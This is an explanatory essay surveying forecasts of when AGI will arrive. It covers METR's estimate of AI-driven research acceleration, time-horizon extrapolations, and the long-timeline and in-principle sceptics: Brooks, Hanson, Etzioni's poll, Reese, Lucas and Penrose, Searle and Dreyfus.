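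Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI is now making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026. They made several new calculations:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
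| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the amount of uplift that each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

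They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, and a single report was the main reason it moved by roughly three years.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all of them use measurements or surveys from one company. METR's central estimate is also quite fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks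 than other companies' are.

The difference matters a lot for the forecast. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI is still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that is the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. So depending on which models METR counts, AI has sped up progress either dramatically or roughly as much as one well-informed forecaster predicted.

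Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

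The reports from staff are harder to use. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If this were true, one might expect the company to be progressing much more than twice as fast. Either they overestimate their productivity or something else limits progress (probably both). In May, METR (2026) had itself criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people are bad at judging this sort of thing.

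Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, gives a related reason why much faster coding need not make research much faster. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, and she can use new code only as fast as she can do the rest of her job, then AI that wrote all her code instantly would only double her output. So a company that produces many times as much code has not necessarily produced many times as much research. Some of the extra code may be for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.

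The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more moderate than the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about themselves.

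That reading of the evidence seems reasonable. METR's result makes early dates more likely, but it concerns well-specified tasks at one company, and getting from there to all white-collar work still depends on the feedback loop continuing to strengthen. The recent doubling time of four months comes partly from models that Anthropic built after October 2025, when its progress had already accelerated. A forecaster who halves that figure because AI has doubled the speed of research is probably counting some of the same acceleration twice.

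### Can the trend carry this much weight?

A system that fails half the time is a poor replacement for an employee, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. The usual reply is that the 80% horizon is growing exponentially too. The gap is a factor of about ten, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, models should reach 80% success in about 13 months on tasks they complete half the time today.

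This works only if the gap stays the same size, and many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. The stricter standard also noticeably changes the dates. Kokotajlo's requirement of one working year at 80% reliability is 10.7 doublings from 70 minutes. At four months each, those doublings would take 43 months from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, until September 2029. His median in April was mid-2028, so he must partly be expecting the doublings to speed up.

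METR says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the worked example starts at the limit of what METR can measure. If the true horizon were 8 hours, the example would need only one more doubling, which would add four to seven months. A more serious problem is that nobody can now check whether the trend is continuing. Forecasters have had to turn to uplift, revenue and capability indices, which measure something else or depend on people's own reports.

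Ramez Naam and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object that benchmark tasks differ from real work. A benchmark task has a clear goal and a way to score the result, while much of the difficulty in an ordinary job is working out what people want, remembering what happened last month and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. Hassabis forecasts an early date but largely agrees about what is missing. In April he listed learning continuously from experience, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still have to solve.

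People who forecast early dates can answer that customers are paying quickly growing amounts for real work. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Revenue shows that AI is useful, but a tool that does a third of someone's job can earn a great deal without being close to doing the rest. A better answer is that AI research is unusually similar to a benchmark, because researchers can score many of their experiments automatically. AI could then automate AI research while still being poor at other jobs, and the resulting systems might learn to do those jobs. Whether that would take months or decades is much less certain, and time horizons don't measure it.

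Toby Ord has raised the possibility that growth in AI spending will slow. Past progress depended on companies buying far more computing each year, and they can't do this forever. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. So far, the money available for computing is growing faster. But Anthropic's revenue was around $10 billion in early 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. Three more years of this would take it to $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world economic output.

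In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project expected growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, not counting any help from AI. This gives forecasters with early medians a reason to assign some probability to much later dates too. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, some of the growth that made an early date plausible will probably have ended.

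A slowdown in spending doesn't by itself mean AGI is far off, though. If the doubling time rose from four months to fourteen, AI systems would still reach a 50% horizon of one working year in 2034. A sceptic who expects AGI to take a century has to argue either that the trend will stop or that AI systems could complete long software tasks and still lack most of what general intelligence requires.

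## The view that it will take a century or more

Rodney Brooks is the best-known researcher to expect AGI to take more than a century. He has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In an essay on the future of robotics, he wrote that he would never have gone into the field if he didn't think AGI was possible in principle. But he suspects that people may not be clever enough to work out how to build it.

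### Brooks's dates

In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked Brooks when computers would be as capable as the brain. He rewrote the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans" and answered that they were "well over 100 years" away, maybe many hundred. He estimated 50 to 100 years for a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog.

His version is stricter than the original because it also requires consciousness. That probably doesn't explain much of why his estimate is so late, because a year later he gave Ford 2200 as his date for human-level AI. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300. In 2025 he told the writer Om Malik that AGI "could be 300 years away", according to *best thing i read this week* (2025). That is a possibility rather than a 50% date, but several years of rapid progress in language models had evidently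 not persuaded him to give an early date.

The predictions he checks each year are much more modest. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), he expects machines in 2029 to be only as smart as a mouse. His own list from January 2018 has a system with a mouse's level of "ongoing existence" no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would not arrive in his lifetime, meaning not until after 2049. In the summer of 2026, Brooks still listed all three as open in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the machine arrives sooner, and a robot with a six-year-old's understanding in 2055 would contradict none of these. Even if every prediction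 on the list proved correct, that would be weak evidence for 2200.

### His reasons

In his 2019 essay, Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before computers can drive, because a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had just said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably much further, because driving needs only a small part of human intelligence.

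The logic is fine, but Urmson's figure seems to describe how long driverless cars will take to spread, which can take decades longer than building one. A reader objected in the comments that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that those would work only in limited areas, whereas he meant cars that can drive anywhere. Even on Brooks's reading of the figure, the argument puts the earliest date for AGI between 2049 and 2069, and it doesn't explain why his own forecast is more than a century later.

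Brooks gives a more general reason in his 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much more, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. The artificial neuron took its modern form in 1960, deep learning beat older methods of labelling images in 2012, and large language models came about a decade later. He thinks software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. Research time determines when the machine first exists, but the time it takes to spread also matters if AGI is defined by the jobs it has taken over.

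These durations could imply a late date for AGI, though Brooks doesn't derive one from them. If AGI needs ten new ideas, each building on the last, and each takes 10 to 20 years, the wait is 100 to 200 years. If researchers can work on all ten at once, it could be closer to 20. And if AI systems speed up research, as the AI Futures Project expects, every step gets shorter. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, or whether they have to come in order.

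In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) adds that today's networks still rely on a very primitive model of a neuron, developed between 1943 and 1960. He expects researchers to try many replacements over the next ten years without finding a clear winner. But an old, simple component isn't necessarily inadequate, and networks built from it have already surprised him. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on its next big thing between 2023 and 2027, and that it would grow out of work already published. He was right, but admits he had no idea it would be language models.

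### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, reached a similar date by asking specialists how far their own fields had come. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, describes going back to a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2012. He guessed that in twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where they started to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. The veterans he asked there roughly agreed. At a constant pace:

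total years = 20 ÷ fraction covered

This gives 400 years for 5% and 200 years for 10%. Twenty of those years had already passed, so the fields would reach human level between 2192 and 2392. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries", at current rates.

He kept asking people until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. The table below shows some of them, with the dates they imply if progress continues at a constant pace.

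| Field | Respondent | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | After 3994 |

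The answers differ so much that the date for AGI depends heavily on which fields it needs. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts that date 372 years after 2020.

Hanson asked only about 15 people, whom he happened to meet at conferences and private events. AI Impacts put much the same question to machine learning researchers in 2016, and the median of 107 usable answers was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts kept only the respondents who met that condition, the median rose to 142 years, while respondents with under ten years' experience gave a median of 24. This supports Hanson's reply, although the experienced group had only eight people.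 Experienced researchers may have a better sense of how hard the problems are. Or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case averaging over a long career makes the current pace look too slow.

The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. Suppose ability in some field doubles every five years, and so grows sixteenfold in twenty. If that growth covers 5% of the distance to human level, the field now stands at about a nineteenth of human ability and needs 4.2 more doublings. Those would take 21 years, whereas Hanson's method gives 380. People working in such a field should have noticed the acceleration, since the field would gain four times as much in the second decade as in the first. When Hanson asked about this, four of his respondents reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown, and the others gave no answer. In the 2016 survey, 67% reported acceleration.

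A constant pace may also have depended on rapidly growing computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Sustaining that for 372 years would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, which is physically absurd. So if each further 5% really needs another thousandfold increase, progress will stall long before human level. If it doesn't, researchers may be much closer than 5% suggests, because most of the visible gains come near the end. A straight-line extrapolation is therefore a poor guide, and its date could be too early or too late.

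Hanson also has a broader defence that doesn't depend on extrapolating in a straight line. According to AI Impacts, he thinks the current boom looks much like earlier ones. If nobody knows how much research remains, and progress doesn't come in huge jumps, then it would be quite a coincidence for AGI to be only five years away. This is a reasonable starting point for someone with no measurements, but it should be revised in light of evidence about what systems can do, and there is far more of that evidence now than in 2012. He also distrusts researchers who say AGI is 50 years away, because people give different dates when the question is rephrased and are overconfident about abstract, distant things. That objection seems to apply equally to estimates of what fraction of the way to human level we have come.

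### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of AAAI, the field's main professional society in America. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows answered:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
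| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and added the last two groups together to argue that experts weren't worried. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was annoyed to find his answer used this way. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the result was predictable from Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI. They added that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom, but maintained that his poll had contributed useful data.

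Dafoe and Russell were right about the categories, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. We therefore can't tell from the poll how many fellows expected a wait of centuries. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one who did: "Centuries most likely. But not never." The poll also concerns superintelligence, which a person could expect long after AGI, and it doesn't specify how probable arrival has to be.

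The 20 people who chose "never" are the more striking result, since Bostrom had told Reese that it was overconfident to see almost no chance of AGI even over several hundred years. Etzioni's question doesn't distinguish between their possible reasons. Some may think that brains do something no computer can, while others may think the problem is too hard or expect people to decide against building such a system.

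### The argument from missing parts

Most people who expect a long wait argue that present systems lack something important and that nobody knows how to supply it. Gary Marcus, for example, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that existing techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense. Brooks's list is longer:

- **Truth.** Brooks says language models "don't know what's true" and only know which words go together, in a Newsweek interview that Robust AI's *The Myth Buster* excerpts. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, it invented library functions with plausible names.
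- **Memory.** A person knows what has changed since yesterday. Brooks thinks a language model would need some record of past events, and probably continuous updating of the model itself, to keep track in the same way.
- **Learning from little.** A four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle on a first visit to a house. Language models need vast numbers of examples, and training one can cost billions of dollars.
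- **Physical skill.** Robots can't reliably handle several small objects in one hand, or help a frail person out of bed.

Brooks thinks robots are limited partly by the usual training methods. He distinguishes a situated machine, which responds to its surroundings, from an embodied one, which must also deal with the forces on its own body. In his view, companies train robots like video game characters, and ignore or cancel out the forces and inertia that real tasks depend on. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic" compared to human hands after 2036. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he calls the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

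Each extra requirement for AGI can only delay it, unlike the extra routes in Bostrom's argument, which can only bring it forward. Suppose AGI needs five missing abilities, and each has a 50% chance of existing by 2050. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one discovery would supply them all, the chance is still 50%.

Recent history suggests that the obstacles are at least somewhat dependent on one another. Researchers used to treat translation, question answering, summarizing and programming as largely separate problems, but training bigger networks on more text improved all of them together. Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle in a long list would have greatly underestimated the chance of this. More text may not help much with touch, though, and there is no collection of touch data comparable to the internet.

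A list of unsolved problems also doesn't determine when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis's list overlaps a good deal with Brooks's, yet Hassabis expects AGI within a few years. Their forecasts differ by about 170 years mainly because they disagree about how fast researchers will solve these problems, and perhaps about how many problems nobody has noticed yet.

Brooks told Malik that AI researchers may have gaps in their understanding that they haven't noticed, and compared them to Newton. Newton failed at alchemy because changing one element into another requires changing the nucleus, and nobody knew then that atoms had one. Brooks suggested that AI researchers may likewise be working with "the wrong kind of stuff". Taken literally, this comes close to denying that any program could be an AGI, a much stronger claim than that the right program is hard to find.

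The analogy does show that a missing idea can hold people up for centuries. Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen in 1919, more than two hundred years after Newton's attempts. But Dafoe and Russell use the same science to make the opposite point. In 1933, Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, it is very hard to say when somebody will have it. This supports a wide distribution like Bostrom's better than it supports any particular late date.

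### Which obstacles have fallen, and who still says centuries

Machines have progressed most in language. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos, and human judges rated only 26.7% of its sentences true. Describing a simple video is now routine. In 2017 Marcus expected machines to need another 20 to 50 years to read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Language models already do much of this, although he and others dispute how reliably. Brooks wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems had gone "way past the old comparisons", such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He also credits coding assistants with real progress, though in a field he considers narrow.

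Driving is now partly automated. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Brooks reports that it now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But people still help the cars remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent staff so many requests for confirmation that the backlog held up traffic. Brooks had hoped that someone would demonstrate a conversational agent with long-term memory by about 2023, and says he was too optimistic.

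He says that robot hands, and robots' ability to work in homes, have hardly improved. Suction grippers have become much better at picking packages out of a jumbled pile, but hands with fingers have improved very slowly. In the summer of 2026, he knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around a cluttered home with steps, or repeatedly perform even one of the tasks involved in lifting and washing an elderly person.

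Few prominent critics of current AI now go as far as Brooks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, but his claim is about the method and doesn't imply a wait of centuries. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which is cautious only compared with forecasts of two or three years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They focus mostly on how slowly organizations adopt new tools, as in the later stages of Brooks's time scales, so their view is compatible with quite capable machines existing soon. Even the expert panel whose 2026 median forecast for AGI was 2050 expects it 150 years before Brooks's date of 2200.

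Hanson made his estimate of two to four centuries in 2017, and he assumed that people don't manage to emulate brains. Brooks is therefore the clearest current example of this view, and his best evidence now concerns the physical abilities of robots. A machine could do the full range of intellectual work without being able to lift anyone out of bed, so slow progress in robotics need not delay AGI if AGI is defined by intellectual work. Slow progress would matter a great deal if, as Brooks has long suspected, a machine has to act in the physical world before it can properly understand it.

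## The view that brains are not computers

Brooks accepts that a machine could in principle match a person, and doubts only that people can build one soon. Other sceptics raise objections that more research might never overcome. Some say the brain does things no computer can do, and others say nobody could find the right program even if one exists.

These sceptics agree on little besides their conclusion, though writers often group them together. Reese thinks the mind may be more than a mechanism. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from mathematical logic. The philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus argue from what understanding and skill require. Jobst Landgrebe, who has run AI companies, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive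 Science*, accept that thinking is computation but claim that the search for the right program is hopeless in practice.

| Objectors | What they deny or doubt | Could a machine do all the intellectual work people do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reese | That the brain only computes | No |
| Lucas and Penrose | That any program can match human mathematical insight | Not all of it |
| Searle | That running a program is enough for understanding | Yes, but it might understand none of it |
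| Dreyfus | That people can write down skill as rules | Perhaps, if it learned and had something like a human body and needs |
| Landgrebe and Smith | That anyone can model a mind well enough to run it on a computer | No |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | That anyone can find the program by learning from data in a realistic time | In principle yes, in practice no |

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models in a similar way. Some imply that no computer could produce human-level language, others that producing it would take too long, and others that no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that surprisingly many arguments that sound like one of the first two, stronger claims are really about learning. Claims about learning are much easier to test with new systems than claims about what is possible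 in principle.

### Reese and the three questions

Reese told Foerch that he does not believe people will ever create a machine as intelligent as a human. If you draw a line from the abacus to the calculator to the iPhone and keep drawing, he said, you don't get to a human being. In his view, people who disagree are assuming "that nothing is going on in your brain other than computation". He sounded less certain when Wiltz interviewed him for *Who's Afraid of General AI?* (2018), saying that he didn't disbelieve in AGI but had seen no evidence that it would happen. If it is possible, he thought, people will have to evolve it, because they don't understand intelligence well enough to engineer it.

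His book *The Fourth Age* (2018) leaves out his own opinion. It argues that what people believe about AGI depends mostly on how they answer three questions, which a review, AI and Faith's *The Fourth Age*, sets out:

1. What is the universe made of? It could be atoms alone, or atoms and something else, such as spirit or mental experience.
2. What are we? We could be machines, or animals with some living quality that machines lack, or something different from both because we have consciousness or a soul.
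3. What is the self? It could be a trick of the mind, something real that science can't explain, or a soul.

Someone who answers "atoms", "machines" and "a trick" will probably expect AGI eventually. For everyone else, Reese offers a comparison with the cargo cults of Melanesia. During the Second World War, islanders saw American planes land with supplies. They later built bamboo runways and control towers, but no planes came. Reese asks whether people trying to build a conscious computer are making the same mistake by copying the outward form of a mind without whatever makes it work.

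Reese is probably right that most people answer these questions before they look at any AI system, but their answers tell us less about whether AGI is possible than he suggests. He objects to the view that everything is atoms because it leaves little room for free will, makes people nothing special and provides no universal moral code. These are reasons to dislike the view, but they don't affect whether a computer could do an accountant's job. A person can also believe in the soul and expect AGI, if she thinks the soul explains experience or moral worth but isn't needed for writing software.

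Reese also told Wiltz in 2018 that a machine that took in everything ever written would not necessarily pass the Turing test, and in the same period he told Foerch that machines were "nowhere near" passing. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture, but only 36% of the time without that role. The chats were short, and developers train such models on human feedback as well as text, but Reese's claim that machines are "nowhere near" passing is clearly no longer true.

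The other claim concerns transfer learning, which means applying knowledge from one setting to another. Reese called it "the whole ball of wax". He asked Wiltz to imagine a trout in a river and an identical trout in a bottle of formaldehyde. A person can say at once whether they weigh the same or have the same temperature, without ever having compared two such fish. Reese thought no machine could learn to do this from data, because there are too many combinations of things to compare. Language models now routinely answer questions like these. His broader prediction, that no machine will be as intelligent as a person, is still open, but the trout example doesn't support it.

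His example of the nematode worm is better. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet the OpenWorm project had not reproduced its behaviour from them, and according to Reese its members didn't know whether they ever could. (He says they had been trying for 20 years, but the project began in 2011.) This shows how little researchers know about neurons. A map of the worm's wiring doesn't give the strength of each connection, for example. These gaps in knowledge are a good reason to expect brain emulation to be slow, but they aren't evidence that a worm does something no computer can do.

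### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Lucas tried to prove that a mind can't be a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument goes as follows:

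1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the same truths of arithmetic as some person. Because the machine follows fixed rules, it corresponds to a formal system, F.
2. If F includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G. If it did, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false, and F would be inconsistent.
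4. So F cannot prove G, which means that G is true. The person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person therefore knows a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement. Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

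The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the person has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if her reasoning is F, she can't prove that F is consistent either, and she has no advantage over the machine.

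People can feel sure that a system is consistent and be wrong. Gottlob Frege, a leading logician, spent years building a system as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. A program that reproduced all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be far more complicated than Frege's system, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that we may well be machines but be unable to find out which ones.

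Lucas answered that people are consistent in the way that matters, because they correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. Penrose set aside careless slips and considered only what mathematicians would regard as beyond doubt. But a machine can correct its mistakes too, and the theorem requires perfect consistency, which even a very reliable person may lack. Most logicians who have written about the argument think it fails. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no person can ever solve, and nobody has ruled out the second possibility.

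If Penrose were right, the brain would need some physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, since a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, although perhaps extremely slowly. (Bostrom told Gigaom that a quantum computer might help but that he didn't think AGI would need one.) Penrose therefore proposed new physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once, and he suggested that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state after a time of about

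τ = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E measures the gravitational difference between the two states. He thinks that no computation could reproduce the outcome of the collapse. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain makes use of such collapses in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. As Guerzhoy notes, thinking could then still be computation in some sense, but of a kind that no ordinary computer can perform.

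In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long a superposition could last in the brain before surrounding ions and water molecules made its quantum effects disappear. He estimated about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing. A superposition in a microtubule would then end too early to affect neurons, which take at least a thousandth of a second to fire, about ten billion times as long.

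Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the wrong superposition. They estimated that the correct one would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and argued that ordered water around the microtubules could extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, which would be long enough. Even then, the theory would also require that gravity cause the collapse, that the outcome be impossible to compute, and that the brain use it for reasoning. No experiment has confirmed any of these.

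Lucas and Penrose predict that no machine will ever be able to prove everything that mathematicians can see to be true. This is hard to test because a programmer can always give a machine any particular truth as an axiom. Many readers also take from Penrose the looser idea that machines will be poor at mathematics because they lack insight. Recent results count against that idea. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and mathematicians have since used AI to prove new results. These successes do not weaken the formal argument, which was already weak.

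### Searle's Chinese room

Searle thinks the brain is a machine that produces understanding by biological means. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he denies that a computer could understand anything just by running the right program.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of English instructions for matching and copying Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, the man passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what the man does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. He thought the same of a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, comparing it to a simulated fire, which doesn't burn anything.

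In the version Reese told Bostrom, the man looks up each character of the message in a huge library until he reaches a book that contains the right answer. Reese concluded that the lack of understanding puts "a really concrete limit" on what the machine can do. Searle's argument doesn't support that conclusion, because the room's answers are perfect by assumption, so whatever it lacks makes no difference to its work.

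Bostrom gave two replies on Gigaom's podcast. The first was that the man is only part of the system. If anything understands Chinese, it is the man, the books and the room together, just as a computer's performance depends on the whole machine with its program and memory. Reese objected, as Searle had, that the man could memorize all the books and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand the messages.

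Bostrom's other reply was that memorizing such a library is physically impossible. If only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point in a Chinese message, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible messages of 80 characters, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and a conversation can be much longer than that. Any real system that answers well must therefore store something far smaller than a list of answers. Bostrom suggested that understanding may partly consist of this compression. Someone who understands a subject knows its regularities, perhaps through a mental model, and can use them to handle new cases. If so, a compact program might understand Chinese even though an impossibly large library might not.

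This works well against Reese's library but less well against Searle's original room, where the man's program could be quite compact. Searle would say that the man still learns no Chinese by following it. His argument depends on whether our intuitions about the man are reliable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or piece of a word. A man who did one operation a second would need over 6,000 years for each. Nobody has experience of a process like that, so it seems unwise to be sure what it could or couldn't understand.

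Machine learning doesn't affect Searle's argument, because a trained network is still a program and the man could do its arithmetic by hand. But it gives some support to Bostrom's point about compression. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 60 terabytes of text. The finished model takes up about 16 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times less. It can't have stored most of that text word for word, so it must have picked up regularities instead.

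Searle would deny that a computer understood what it was doing even if it could do all intellectual work. He doesn't predict that machines will fail at any task, so nothing AI systems have achieved by 2026 counts against him, and AGI could arrive just as soon if he is right. Bostrom also sets consciousness aside.

### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus was writing about the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers tried to give machines knowledge as explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people don't work this way. A learner may change gear whenever the car reaches a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the engine and the road without consulting a rule. Adding rules wouldn't solve the problem, because a driver has to know when each rule applies, and if that takes another rule, the rules never end. Programmers also can't list every fact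 that might matter, since what matters depends on the situation.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of your beliefs a new event should change. Checking them all would take far too long. But Guerzhoy points out that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve the problem exactly, and presumably a machine wouldn't have to either.

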